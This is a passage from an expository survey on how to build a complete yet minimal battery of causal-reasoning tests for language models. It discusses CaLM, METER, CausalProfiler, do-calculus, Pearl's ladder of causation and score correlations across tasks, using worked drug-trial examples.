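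Dalal and colleagues also ran 60 experiments to see whether causal reasoning transfers from one task to another. In each, they trained a model on one task, then on a second, and compared it with a model trained only on the second. BERT gained about 7 points on COPA but scored lower on average on e-CARE, ROPES and WIQA. ERNIE usually gained, though often by only a point or two. They conclude that causal reasoning and knowledge are transferable.

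A shared format could explain much of this more simply than a shared causal skill. COPA has by far the fewest training examples, so almost any practice at choosing between plausible options might help. ROPES has a different format, and training on it together with the other tasks lowered the results. Separating the two explanations would require training a model first on a multiple-choice task unrelated to causes, but all six tasks in the experiments were causal.

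CALM-Bench does badly on the criteria of Yang and colleagues, though they don't discuss it. Five of its tasks are multiple choice, and COPA and e-CARE are among the datasets they criticise. Dalal and colleagues acknowledged that COPA was also close to saturation when CALM-Bench appeared. ROPES comes nearest to the fictional settings that Yang and colleagues want. One of its questions describes two made-up planets, Glarnak and Bornak, with different amounts of global warming, and asks which has more pollutants in its atmosphere. But a model still needs to know, or read in the passage, that pollution and warming go together.

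The two groups disagree about what a causal question is. Dalal and colleagues define causal question answering as needing both causal reasoning and causal knowledge, so in their view a question that needs no background knowledge is incomplete. Yang and colleagues want questions that background knowledge can't answer. Both have a point. A doctor needs medical knowledge as well as reasoning, but a test is of little use if a model's medical knowledge hides its inability to reason. A battery could separate reasoning from knowledge by asking each question twice, once in a familiar setting and once in an invented one with the same causal structure.

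### The diagnostic set as a better precedent

GLUE's diagnostic set is a closer model for CLUE than GLUE's nine scored tasks. Wang and colleagues built the diagnostic set from a list of 33 features of language, not from existing datasets. CLUE would likewise have to start with a list of kinds of causal question and then develop questions of each kind. The diagnostic set's small edits to sentences would also suit causal questions, because changing a few words can turn a question about observing something into one about intervening on it.

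FraCaS, the older test suite that Wang and colleagues' list draws on, is even closer to CLUE. They describe it as designed to test linguistic theories with "a minimal and uniform set of examples", and chose more varied, natural sentences for their own set. CLUE would return to FraCaS's aim of a small set of tests derived from a theory.

GLUE's diagnostic set is a limited precedent for CLUE. Its results don't count towards the GLUE score, and Wang and colleagues did not expect them to reflect how well a model does in practical use. In CLUE the equivalent set would be the whole test, so its list would need a much stronger defence than GLUE's.

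The diagnostic set has a category for the kind of question that Yang and colleagues rejected. Its "factivity" examples test whether "I did not recognize that X" implies X, much like the question about whether Ed was convinced. Yang and colleagues are right that this isn't causal reasoning. But a model that misreads "the drug failed to prevent" will get a causal question wrong even if its causal reasoning is sound. A few questions like the factivity examples, reported separately, would help to explain such mistakes.

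### What researchers have built since

Nobody appears to have built a battery under the name CLUE by December 2026, though several groups have built parts of one. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) presents CaLM, an evaluation with its own leaderboard. *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) lists CaLM as having 46 causal tasks and 126,334 examples. It is the most obvious attempt at breadth, but a set that large was not meant to be minimal.

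Li and colleagues had language models turn each of 1,200 causal questions from an existing dataset into 36 variants. After sampling and checking by hand, they kept 8,920 examples. Some variants ask the original question, while others ask whether the question can be answered at all, or whether a given chain of causes is valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 99.8% of the original questions right but only 59.5% of the questions about causal chains. This supports the suspicion that right answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of causal reasoning. Some of the low scores may be due to how the questions are written, though. In one task, a model must classify conclusions with labels such as "incorrect but prone to correctness", which a careful person might also find hard to apply.

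More recent tests use the ladder explicitly:

- *CausalT5k* (2026) labels its questions by rung and by 18 types of case, and also tests whether a model gives in to pressure or refuses when it should.
- *METER* (2026) has 4,145 short texts, each with questions at three causal levels.
- Leban (2026), in *CausalDS*, generates a structural causal model, data from it and a story to go with them, then asks questions on all three rungs. Because the scenes are artificial, a model is less likely to have memorised them.

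These tests are closer to what Yang and colleagues asked for than most of the 39 they reviewed, but none has become the common standard that GLUE was. In 2019 a team could report one GLUE score for a new language model, whereas *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) reports results on seven benchmarks for its model trained for causal reasoning.

Even tests that use the same ladder define its levels differently. For Pearl, and for Yang and colleagues, the lowest level is association, such as how often treated patients survive. In *METER*, it is finding the causal relations that a text describes and separating them from association. A model could do well on the lowest level under one definition and badly under the other.

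## What an exhaustive causal battery would have to cover

Nobody can tell whether a causal battery is exhaustive without knowing everything it should cover. If a designer lists 20 types of causal question and a battery tests 15 of them, it covers 75% of the list, but that figure doesn't measure how much of causal reasoning the list omits.

Researchers have defined the range of causal questions in at least three ways. Some include every question one can ask about a structural causal model. Others compile lists of tasks. A few write programs that generate causal models at random and define the range as everything the program could produce.

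### Every question about a causal model

Bareinboim and colleagues turn each rung of the ladder of causation into a formal language. The languages differ only in the probabilities that their statements may contain:

| Rung | Basic probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | P(Y = y) | The probability that a patient recovers |
| Doing | P(Yₓ = y) | The probability that a patient would recover if someone gave him the drug |
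| Imagining | P(Yₓ = y, Z_w = z) | The probability that a patient would recover with the drug and stay ill without it |

Yₓ is the value that Y would take if someone set X to x, so the middle row is another way of writing P(Y = y | do(X = x)). The top rung allows several such conditions in one probability, even if they involve incompatible values of X, such as taking a drug and not taking it. In all three languages, one can add and multiply these probabilities and compare the results.

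On this definition, a battery is exhaustive if it covers everything the top-rung language can express. *Probabilistic Reasoning Across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) proves that each language can express more than the one below it. It also gives axioms for each language that are enough to derive every statement in that language that is true of all causal models.

Three rungs are enough even for questions that put one "what if" inside another. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure and also acts directly on the heart. A doctor might ask whether a patient would have recovered if he had taken the drug but his blood pressure had stayed where it would have been without the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues show that such a question can always be rewritten in the language of the top rung.

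### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem shows why a battery needs questions on all three rungs. Bareinboim and colleagues say that a rung of a causal model *collapses* into a lower one if every other model that agrees with that model on all the lower-rung statements also agrees with it on the higher rung. The lower-rung facts would then be enough to work out the higher-rung ones. According to the theorem, the models for which any rung collapses form a set of measure zero, which is the exact form of the earlier result about models drawn at random. The proof assumes only that there are finitely many variables and values and no causal cycles.

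Two pairs of models illustrate the problem. In the first, the cure model (X ← U, Y ← X) and the mild-case model (X ← U, Y ← U) produce the same records but predict different outcomes if everyone takes the drug.

The general proof uses the same method. For any causal model whose variables are related, one can build a second model that produces the same observational data, but in which a single hidden variable drives everything and no observed variable affects another. Observational data alone are therefore never enough to determine the effects of interventions.

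The second pair shows the gap between doing and imagining, with the drug that either does nothing or cures half of the patients and harms the rest. To write both possibilities as models, let X and U be two independent fair coins. In the *no-effect model*, Y ← U. In the *split-effect model*, Y ← X xor U, which means that Y is 1 when X and U differ. A quarter of the patients belong to each row of this table:

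| X (drug) | U | No-effect model: without drug / with drug | Split-effect model: without drug / with drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ill / ill | ill / recovers |
| 0 | 1 | recovers / recovers | recovers / ill |
| 1 | 0 | ill / ill | ill / recovers |
| 1 | 1 | recovers / recovers | recovers / ill |

A trial can't distinguish the two models. The records can't either, because each combination of X and Y makes up a quarter of the records in both models.

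A patient who took the drug and stayed ill would have stayed ill without it if the no-effect model is true (third row), but would have recovered without it if the split-effect model is true (fourth row). Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar example of a patient who dies, and point out that the distinction matters for deciding who or what to blame.

Suppose the split-effect model is true and a program answers every question by simulating the no-effect model. The program would correctly answer every question about seeing and doing but get the question about this patient wrong, so it would earn a perfect score on a battery that stopped at the second rung.

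The gap can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures it by the extra information needed to answer questions on a higher rung, given all the answers on a lower one. The paper proves that even for simple models with yes-or-no variables, this amount can grow with the square of the number of variables.

### Different questions on the same rung

The theorem implies that some, but not necessarily all, questions on a higher rung cannot be answered with information from lower rungs alone. The invented drug from the hospital example illustrates this.

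A trial would show that 40% of patients survive without the drug, or 4,000 in a population of 10,000. The hospital's records show 2,270 survivors among the patients who did not take it, so the other 1,730 people who would survive without the drug are among the 2,900 who took it. About 60% of the treated patients would therefore have survived anyway. In fact 74% survived, so the drug raised survival among the people who took it. Combining the trial result with the hospital's records is enough to answer this counterfactual question about patients who had already taken the drug.

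The same figures don't determine how many of the 2,150 treated survivors the drug saved. Of the treated patients, 750 died, and 1,170 would have died without the drug. The drug saved 420 people if all 750 would have died anyway, and 1,170 if all 750 would otherwise have lived. The true number, calculated from the equations, is 645, but someone who has only the trial and the totals from the records can't narrow it further than between 420 and 1,170.

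A counterfactual section would need both kinds of question, because the first kind alone would miss much of what makes counterfactuals hard. It would also need to allow answers other than single numbers, because the second kind can't be asked fairly without them.

Questions about doing vary as well. Giving the drug to nobody (40% survival) is better than giving it to everybody (25%), but a hospital could also give it only to patients with high blood pressure. All 2,375 of these patients would live, as would about 2,338 of the rest, for an overall survival rate of 47%. The formal language can express this policy as a combination of simpler probabilities. But a battery with questions only about treating everybody or nobody would not test whether a model could find the best of the three policies.

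It can also be unclear which rung a causal quantity belongs to. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) addresses this question because earlier discussions usually lacked an explicit rule in terms of potential outcomes, the values an outcome would take under each treatment. A designer who counts questions per rung needs such a rule.

### What the completeness of do-calculus covers

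Causal inference already has a famous result with the word "complete" in it. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain *do*. The causal graph determines when each rule applies:

- Rule 1 lets us add or drop an observation that has no bearing on the outcome.
- Rule 2 lets us replace an action with an observation when the two would tell us the same about the outcome.
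- Rule 3 lets us add or drop an action that has no effect on the outcome.

The rules produce the adjustment formula for the invented drug, with Z as blood pressure, in three lines:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | do(X), Z = z) P(Z = z | do(X))
= Σ_z P(Y | do(X), Z = z) P(Z = z)
= Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The first line follows from ordinary probability. The second uses rule 3, since the drug doesn't affect the blood pressure that doctors measured before prescribing it. The third uses rule 2. Among patients with the same blood pressure, nothing that influences the prescription also influences survival, so seeing that a patient took the drug is as informative as making him take it.

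The rules can also succeed where the obvious adjustment fails. Suppose a hidden cause affects both X and Y, but X affects Y only through Z, and the hidden cause does not touch Z. Then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Z = z | X = x) Σ_x′ P(Y | X = x′, Z = z) P(X = x′).

The first factor is the effect of X on Z, which we can read directly from the records. The inner sum is the effect of Z on Y, adjusted for X. Combining the two gives the effect of X on Y without measuring the hidden cause. This is the front-door adjustment, and the formula for the drug is a back-door adjustment.

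Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, proved that if the graph and the observed distribution determine the effect of an action, some sequence of the rules turns that effect into a formula that contains only observed quantities. They assume that the graph is known and that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Shpitser and Pearl reached the result independently and, in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012), extended it to effects within a subgroup, such as patients with high blood pressure.

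This kind of completeness leaves out much that a battery should test. The rules take a causal graph as given, so they don't help anyone find one, and they use no knowledge beyond it. An ordinary causal graph can't show, for example, that a drug does nothing in people who lack a certain enzyme. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (2020) develops further rules for such knowledge and proves that deciding whether an effect can't be identified from the data then becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Counterfactuals also need their own methods, and *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives complete algorithms for those that experiments can settle.

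*On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, November 2026) shows a gap in do-calculus even for questions without counterfactuals. Its example has four observed variables, W, X, Z and T, and one hidden variable. The researcher has three tables, which show how X varies with Z, how X varies with T, and how Z varies with W, but no data on W and T together. The graph and the tables still determine how W and T vary together, but no sequence of do-calculus rules can derive it.

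This doesn't overturn the earlier proofs, which Kivva and colleagues confirm for the problems those proofs addressed. Kivva and colleagues also use a strict definition of a derivation, in which each step may rewrite only terms already in the expression and may not introduce new ones. But real data often come in partial tables from studies that measured different things, and a battery based on the classical results would leave such cases out.

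Even where the rules are complete, a test of each rule would not be an exhaustive test of identification. A language model might apply each rule correctly when told which one to use but fail to find the right sequence by itself, just as someone can know every rule of algebra and still not see how to solve an equation.

### CaLM's list of 21 scenarios

A list of tasks can include skills that the formal account takes for granted. The longest one comes from *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, the 2024 evaluation known as CaLM. It adds a "rung 0" to the ladder for causal discovery, or finding out what causes what, and divides the four levels into 21 scenarios:

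| Level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Discovery (4) | Pairwise causal discovery; event causality identification; abstract reasoning; causal attribution |
| Association (2) | Correlation; explaining away (learning of one cause makes another less likely) |
| Intervention (7) | Average treatment effect; back-door adjustment; front-door adjustment; instrumental variables (which affect the outcome only through the treatment); collider bias (two causes look related because we selected cases by their common effect); whether an effect is identifiable; controlled direct effect (the effect of X with an intermediate variable held fixed) |
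| Counterfactuals (8) | Actual causality; causal explanation; effect of the treatment on the treated; natural direct effect; natural indirect effect; probability of necessity; probability of sufficiency; counterfactual reasoning |

Questions about natural direct and indirect effects are nested, like the one about the drug and blood pressure. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause. For the treated survivors in the hospital, it is 645 out of 2,150, or 30%. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome in someone who had neither.

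A task is a scenario with a particular dataset or question format, such as yes-or-no, multiple choice, probability calculation or open answer. Each of the 46 tasks exists in English and Chinese, which makes 92 "causal targets". Some tasks use ordinary language, and others use symbols or mathematics.

CaLM tested 28 models on all of this. According to its survey of earlier work, researchers had tested a typical model on 18% of the scenarios and 10% of the tasks. CaLM's 100% coverage is useful because it lets readers compare the models on the same questions, but it is coverage of CaLM's own list, so it doesn't show that the list is complete.

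The paper more modestly calls the framework's design space "broad, if not complete". A chapter on gaps gives examples of causal questions about computer code, images and video, none of which the dataset includes. Another example is counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a decision about someone would have been the same if, say, their gender had been different. CaLM also tests models only by prompting them, although its framework allows for further training.

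Most of these gaps concern the medium of a question or the way researchers test a model, but the list of scenarios has gaps too. Going by their names, none of the 21 scenarios covers choosing which experiment to run or judging whether a result from one hospital would hold in another. The scenarios also vary in breadth. "Counterfactual reasoning" could cover the whole top rung, but it is listed as one of eight scenarios there, alongside specific quantities such as the probability of necessity.

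### A list that starts from stories

Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) survey the same field in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* and arrive at a very different list. They distinguish general causal relations, such as smoking raising the risk of lung cancer, from contextual ones, such as smoking causing a particular patient's cancer. They cover only contextual relations, which they sort into three categories with eight tasks.

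Six tasks belong to *semantic causality*, which concerns causal relations that a text states or implies. The other two are predicting the effect of an action and reasoning about what would have happened under different circumstances.

| Skill | Place in CaLM | Place in the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one event in a text caused another | Discovery | Semantic |
| Causal attribution | Discovery | Semantic, as finding what was responsible for an outcome |
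| Explaining why a causal relation holds | Counterfactuals | Semantic |
| Judging how strong a cause was | No scenario of that name | Semantic |
| Finding the words in a text that state a cause and an effect | No scenario of that name | Semantic |
| Predicting what an action will do | Seven intervention scenarios | One intervention task |
| Working out whether data can answer a causal question | Intervention | Left out |
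| Interpreting correlations | Association | Left out |

CaLM lists 21 tasks and the survey lists eight, with four task names in common. For the purpose of designing a battery, the two lists place three of those four at different levels. CaLM classifies two as discovery and one as counterfactual, while the survey classifies all three as understanding a text.

The disagreement about explanation comes from two senses of the word. In Pearl's scheme, "why?" is a top-rung question, because explaining an event partly means saying what would have happened otherwise. For Zhao and colleagues, a model explains when it reads a story and describes the link between two events. Both are explanations, but a model could be good at the second and poor at the first.

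Even "intervention" has more than one meaning. Zhao and colleagues use it "in a textual sense", which they distinguish from Pearl's. A question of their kind might describe a dehydrated patient and ask what will happen if a nurse gives him water. A reader can answer that from general knowledge, but the question about giving the invented drug to everybody requires a calculation from the records and the graph. A benchmark's creators could truthfully say that it tests interventions even if it included only one of these kinds of question.

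Combining the lists would give at most 25 entries, fewer if some tasks are the same under different names. The combined list would still be incomplete. Tu and colleagues test whether models can tell from a graph that two variables become independent once a third is known, and neither list names this as a separate task. No list of this kind has a rule for when it is complete, so its designer stops when the literature or the budget runs out.

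### Why listing every case fails

A designer might try to avoid arguing about task types by listing every possible causal situation. Causal graphs are finite, so one could write a question for each.

With three variables, a battery could easily include every shape of causal graph. There are 25 graphs, but only six shapes if we ignore the names of the variables: no arrows, one arrow, a chain, a common cause, a common effect, and an arrow between every pair.

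The number of graphs rises very quickly after that. The mathematician Robert Robinson found a formula for the number of graphs a(n) on n named variables, each calculated from the smaller cases:

a(n) = Σ_{k=1}^{n} (−1)^{k+1} C(n, k) 2^{k(n−k)} a(n − k), with a(0) = 1

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n variables as ones that no arrow points to. Each of them may or may not have an arrow to each of the other n − k variables, which gives the power of 2. The alternating signs correct for counting the same graph several times. For five variables the formula gives

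43,440 − 16,000 + 1,920 − 80 + 1 = 29,281.

Ignoring the variables' names reduces this to 302 shapes, which a large battery could still cover. But that count excludes hidden causes. If each of the ten pairs among five variables may also share a hidden cause, there are 1,024 times as many named graphs, or nearly 30 million. Six variables give 3,781,503 named graphs even without hidden causes.

A graph also leaves out how each variable depends on its causes. If Y is a yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes, there are 16 possible rules for how Y depends on them, such as "if either is present" or "only if both are". With four causes, there are 65,536. The dependence can also be random, with the rules mixed in any proportions, and many different questions can be asked about each model. Any battery can contain only a sample of these cases.

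### Sampling from a generator

If a battery must be a sample, its designer can at least define the population it samples. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) does this for causal machine learning, meaning programs that estimate causal effects from tables of data. The user sets a "space of interest" by choosing which kinds of causal model, question and data to include. The software then generates a random causal graph, may hide some of the variables, and adds rules and random variation to produce a table of data. It picks a question and calculates the right answer by simulating the model.

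The software has the whole model, so nobody has to look up the answer or ask experts for it. Data from real patients can't supply the answer, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment.

Under the paper's coverage guarantee, every causal dataset in the chosen space has a nonzero chance of being sampled. The guarantee applies to models with discrete variables, such as yes-or-no variables, and requires the maximum number of "noise regions". A noise region is a share of the random variation that corresponds to one rule.

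With one yes-or-no cause X, there are four possible rules for Y: always 0, always 1, copy X, or do the opposite of X. The no-effect model applies each of the first two rules to half of the patients, and the split-effect model does the same with the last two. A generator can produce both models if it allows all four rules, in any mixture. If it allowed only one of these pairs, it could never produce two models that agree on every experiment but disagree about a patient.

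However, a chance above zero may be tiny. If a generator drew rules for a variable with four causes, with all 65,536 possible rules equally likely, a battery of 10,000 draws would have about a 14% chance of including "only if all four are present", although that is one of the first rules a person would think of. Panayiotou and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't promise even sampling, and that their software rarely produces some kinds of model, such as linear ones, unless the user asks for them.

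They compared four methods for estimating average effects. One, called DCM, had the lowest average error when effects were linear (0.15, against 0.42 or more for the others) but the highest when small neural networks generated the data (0.028, against 0.016 or less). A battery drawn from only one of these spaces would have given a misleading ranking of the methods for the other. They also found that 11 hand-made models from an earlier benchmark were clustered in a narrow part of the range their software could produce.

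The guarantee covers less than it seems to for a battery of language-model tests. The published version generates only tables of observational data and three types of question, all about the size of an effect: the average effect, the effect within a subgroup, and a counterfactual effect. The paper lists text as future work. Leban's *CausalDS* already writes a story around a generated model, but its range then also depends on which stories its generator can produce, and no theorem covers those.

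A generator would still suit the part of a battery that tests calculation. Its designer could publish the space of cases it draws from and report how often each kind came up, so critics could see what was missing more easily than with hand-picked questions.

### Single events, blame and ordinary language

All three approaches struggle with the kind of causal question that people ask most often, which is what caused one particular event. Suppose two nurses, neither aware of the other, each give a patient a lethal dose. Let A and B be 1 if each nurse gave the dose, and let D be 1 if the patient dies:

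D ← A or B

The formal account answers every counterfactual here. If the first nurse had not given the dose, the patient would still have died, and the same goes for the second. But these answers don't settle whether the first nurse's dose caused the death. If a cause is something without which the event would not have happened, then neither dose caused it, a conclusion most people would reject. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed more elaborate definitions, but they disagree about difficult cases, so a generator can produce the situation but can't supply an undisputed answer.

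CaLM includes "actual causality" among its counterfactual scenarios, and the survey by Zhao and colleagues is entirely about particular situations. Questions about particular situations therefore have a place in a battery, but including them doesn't settle which answers are right.

Responsibility adds another difficulty. Suppose a patient dies because nobody gave him his medicine, though either the nurse on duty or a visitor could have. The two people have the same role in the equation, because the patient would have lived if either had acted. We blame the nurse because giving the medicine was her job. A model needs information about duties to answer as most people would, and no arrow in the graph represents those duties.

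Everyday causal language is also looser than the formal kind. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is true even though most smokers never get it, and the claim doesn't specify a probability. People also use "because" for reasons and evidence, as in "He must be home, because the lights are on", where the lights are evidence that he is home but didn't cause him to be there.

Zhao and colleagues report that language models make systematic mistakes with causal text. GPT models often inferred a causal link between two events where there was none. One proposed explanation is that writers mark causes with phrases like "lead to" and "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. Models in the Qwen family tended to miss causes even when the text gave enough evidence for them. A battery of equations and graphs would not detect either mistake. People also judge causes by degree, and some advanced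 models that did well at choosing the likelier cause in short texts did much worse at rating how strongly each of several events contributed to an outcome.

Researchers now ask single-event questions about AI agents themselves. Who&When, a benchmark in the survey, tests whether a model can identify from the log of a failed task which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. People labelled its cases by hand. AgenTracer creates similar cases automatically, partly by replaying a task with something changed. Replaying gives evidence that a hospital can never have, because the same task can run twice. But if correcting either of two mistakes would have saved the task, replaying identifies both, and a benchmark that accepts only one answer needs a rule for choosing between them.

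## How small a causal battery could be

Every task in a battery takes time to write, check and run, so a designer will want to leave out redundant ones. A task is redundant in theory if the answers to the other tasks logically determine its answers, and in practice if we can predict models' scores on it from their scores on the other tasks.

### Why counterfactual questions alone are not enough

The top rung of the ladder of causation seems to make the lower ones redundant. Take the invented drug, and sort all the patients by what would happen to them with it and without it:

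| | Would survive without the drug | Would die without the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would survive with the drug | 17.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Would die with the drug | 22.5% | 52.5% | 75% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The four figures in the middle are the answers to counterfactual questions. For example, the drug would save 7.5% of patients and kill 22.5%. Adding these figures gives the totals, which are the answers to questions about interventions, but the totals don't determine the four figures.

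A battery of only counterfactual questions would still be a poor test, because a failure wouldn't show what went wrong. The model might have misread the causal graph, adjusted for the wrong variable, made an arithmetic mistake or misunderstood what a counterfactual is.

A model can also get counterfactual questions right without counterfactual reasoning, because a battery contains only a sample of them. If a drug never harms anyone, the share of patients it saves is the survival rate with it minus the rate without it. With rates of 55% and 40%, the drug saves 15% of patients. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to calculate a counterfactual quantity from answers about interventions. A model that always subtracted would pass any test made up of harmless treatments. For the invented drug, subtraction gives −15%,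 which can't be a share of patients. The counterfactual questions therefore need to include some treatments that help some people and harm others.

Questions that are redundant in theory can also be used to check whether a model's answers are consistent. A model that gives 7.5% as the share of patients the drug saves and 22.5% as the share it kills should also answer that giving everybody the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points. If it gives a different figure, we know that at least one of its answers is wrong, even without knowing the right ones.

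### Covering four abilities with two tasks

Suppose a battery has to test four abilities, and its designer can choose from four tasks. Each task requires two of the abilities, and a model passes a task only if it has both.

| Task | Reading a causal graph | Adjusting for confounding | Probability arithmetic | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | | |
| 2 | | | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | | Yes | |
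| 4 | | Yes | | Yes |

Tasks 1 and 2 together cover every ability in the table, and so do tasks 3 and 4. Any other pair misses one ability, and no single task covers them all. The smallest battery therefore has two tasks, but the table gives no reason to prefer one of these pairs over the other, so two teams could each publish a smallest battery with no task in common.

"Minimal" doesn't have to mean "smallest", either. If the designer also had four tasks that each tested a single ability, those four would form a minimal set too, because dropping any of them would leave an ability untested. Yang and colleagues don't say which they mean.

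A two-task battery is good at detecting that something is wrong and bad at showing what. A model that fails task 1 may be unable to read the graph, to adjust for confounding, or to do either. Using all four tasks helps. A model that lacks one ability then fails two tasks, and the pair is different for each ability:

- graph reading: tasks 1 and 3
- adjustment: tasks 1 and 4
- arithmetic: tasks 2 and 3
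- counterfactuals: tasks 2 and 4

But a model that lacks both graph reading and counterfactuals fails all four tasks, and so does one that lacks both adjustment and arithmetic. To identify every combination of missing abilities, the designer would need the four single-ability tasks.

It is hard to write causal reasoning questions that test a single ability, because most causal questions need several at once. One way to isolate an ability is to help the model with the others. For example, a prompt can state which variables to adjust for, or the model can use a calculator. The project page for *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* describes a generator that can write questions with or without numbers. A model that does much better without numbers probably has trouble with arithmetic.

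Once the table exists, a computer can easily find the smallest battery by checking every possible one, since CaLM's 21 scenarios allow only about 2.1 million. Filling in the table is harder, because nobody can be sure which abilities a language model uses to complete a task. If task 1 contained a shortcut, as COPA did, a model could pass tasks 1 and 2 without being able to adjust for confounding, but it would still fail task 4 if given all four. Some overlap between tasks is therefore worth having, even though it makes the battery larger.

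### CaLM's correlations between causal tasks

A designer could avoid the table by looking at scores instead. If models that do better on one task always do better on another, dropping either task will not change the models' ranking.

The largest set of such results for causal tasks is in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, which compares 28 models' accuracy on every pair of its 21 scenarios. Models that did well on one scenario tended to do well on the others, except in spotting collider bias and judging whether data can identify an effect. The correlation was above 0.93 between average treatment effects and controlled direct effects, and between each pair of back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment and instrumental variables. The paper concludes that a model's causal reasoning ability is cohesive and not limited to particular scenarios.

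These figures alone don't justify cutting the battery to a handful of tasks. The correlation was also above 0.93 between counterfactual reasoning, at the top of CaLM's ladder, and pairwise causal discovery, at the bottom. In pairwise discovery, a model has to say whether one of two events caused the other, and which. A designer who relied on the correlation could drop the counterfactual questions and keep the pairwise ones, but knowing which event was the cause doesn't tell us what would have happened without it.

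The high correlations probably come mainly from the choice of models, which ranged from ada, a tiny OpenAI model from 2020, to GPT-4. Across such a range, scores on almost any two tests will correlate, just as shoe size and vocabulary rise together in a school with pupils of all ages. Only nine of the 28 models did better than random guessing on the English questions.

The questions themselves also made scores move together. A guesser would get 16.7% on both of the treatment-effect scenarios above and 33.3% on the three others, so each group probably shared a question format as well as a rung. CaLM's calculation questions overlap even more. When the treatment has no effect on the outcome, the right answer is zero in five different scenarios. When there is an effect but no confounding, three of them (the average effect, the effect on the treated and the natural direct effect) use the same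 formula:

P(Y | X = 1) − P(Y | X = 0)

The formulas for these three differ only when there is a confounder to adjust for, and the five best models got almost none of those questions right. Nearly all of their marks therefore came from questions where several of the scenarios were the same problem under different names.

The researchers also looked separately at three strong models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2, and found that correlations between tasks varied much more. This may mean that stronger models have more distinct skills, but three models are too few to tell, because even unrelated scores would have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time.

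### METER's three questions about one text

Comparisons between rungs are easier to interpret if the questions share the same material. In *METER*, each text comes with one question about discovery, one about an intervention and one about a counterfactual. Every question has five options, so guessing scores 20%. The table gives some results for prompts without worked examples.

| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
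|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning version) | 90.4 | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.2 | 78.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |

All the models do worse as the questions move up the causal ladder from discovery to counterfactuals. People do too, but they lose less than 5 points, while the best models lose about 20. The questions share the same texts, so harder reading can't explain the drop on counterfactuals. Some of the drop may still come from how the researchers made the questions. The discovery answers came from causal links that people had already marked in the texts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers to the other two kinds of question and people then checked them.

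Discovery questions couldn't replace the intervention or counterfactual ones. Qwen3-4B matches Llama 3.3 on discovery but is 25 points behind it on interventions. Whether intervention questions could replace counterfactual ones depends on which models are tested. The correlation between the two scores is 0.96 across the seven leading models and four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but it falls to 0.68 without those four smaller models. Llama 3.3 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next score almost the same on interventions but 8 points apart on counterfactuals. A designer who had tested the whole range of models might drop the counterfactual questions and miss this gap between two of the better models.

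The models' mistakes also changed from rung to rung. The wrong options in *METER* have known faults. Some state true facts from the text that are irrelevant to the cause, and others make claims the text doesn't support, contradict the text, or reverse cause and effect. When Gemini 3 Flash got a discovery question wrong, it chose an irrelevant fact 46% of the time. On counterfactual questions, 51% of its wrong answers were unsupported claims. With options like these, a small battery can give more information about a model's failures without extra tasks.

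### Steps and whole paths

Tests of long causal chains raise the same issue. The effects of the individual links can determine the effect of the whole chain, so a question about the whole chain may seem redundant if a model gets every link right.

Maasch and colleagues tested this with a story about a party. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least 7 candies, Ara is happy if Xinyu is happy or if he gets at least 7 candies, and so on through eight guests, ending with Yasmin. Every route from Xinyu to Yasmin passes through Celine and then Daphne. The researchers wanted the probability that Yasmin would be happy if Xinyu were and unhappy if Xinyu weren't. In this story, the probability for the whole path is the product of the probabilities for its three parts. If these are 0.8 from Xinyu to Celine, 0.5 from Celine to Daphne and 0.5 from Daphne to Yasmin, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

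They dealt out the candies at random many times and asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether Celine would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of the candies. They calculated the probabilities from the answers, so the models didn't need to do any probability arithmetic. They repeated this to get 1,000 estimates of each quantity, and counted a model as right on a quantity if at least 90% of its estimates were within 10% of the true value.

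Only OpenAI's o1 passed everything. GPT-4o did well on much of the test after seeing two worked examples. On average, more than 77% of its estimates for parts of the path were close enough, as were more than 95% of the products of those estimates. But when the questions were directly about the whole path between Xinyu and Yasmin, none of its estimates were close enough. A battery would have to test both the parts and the whole path to show what GPT-4o could do and where it failed.

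GPT-4o also made larger errors when more guests stood between the cause and the effect. In some of its written answers, it followed the chain part of the way and ignored the rest. The test used one simple story, which o1 could already handle in 2024, so today's leading models would probably handle it easily. But longer chains may still show differences between models that get every individual link right.

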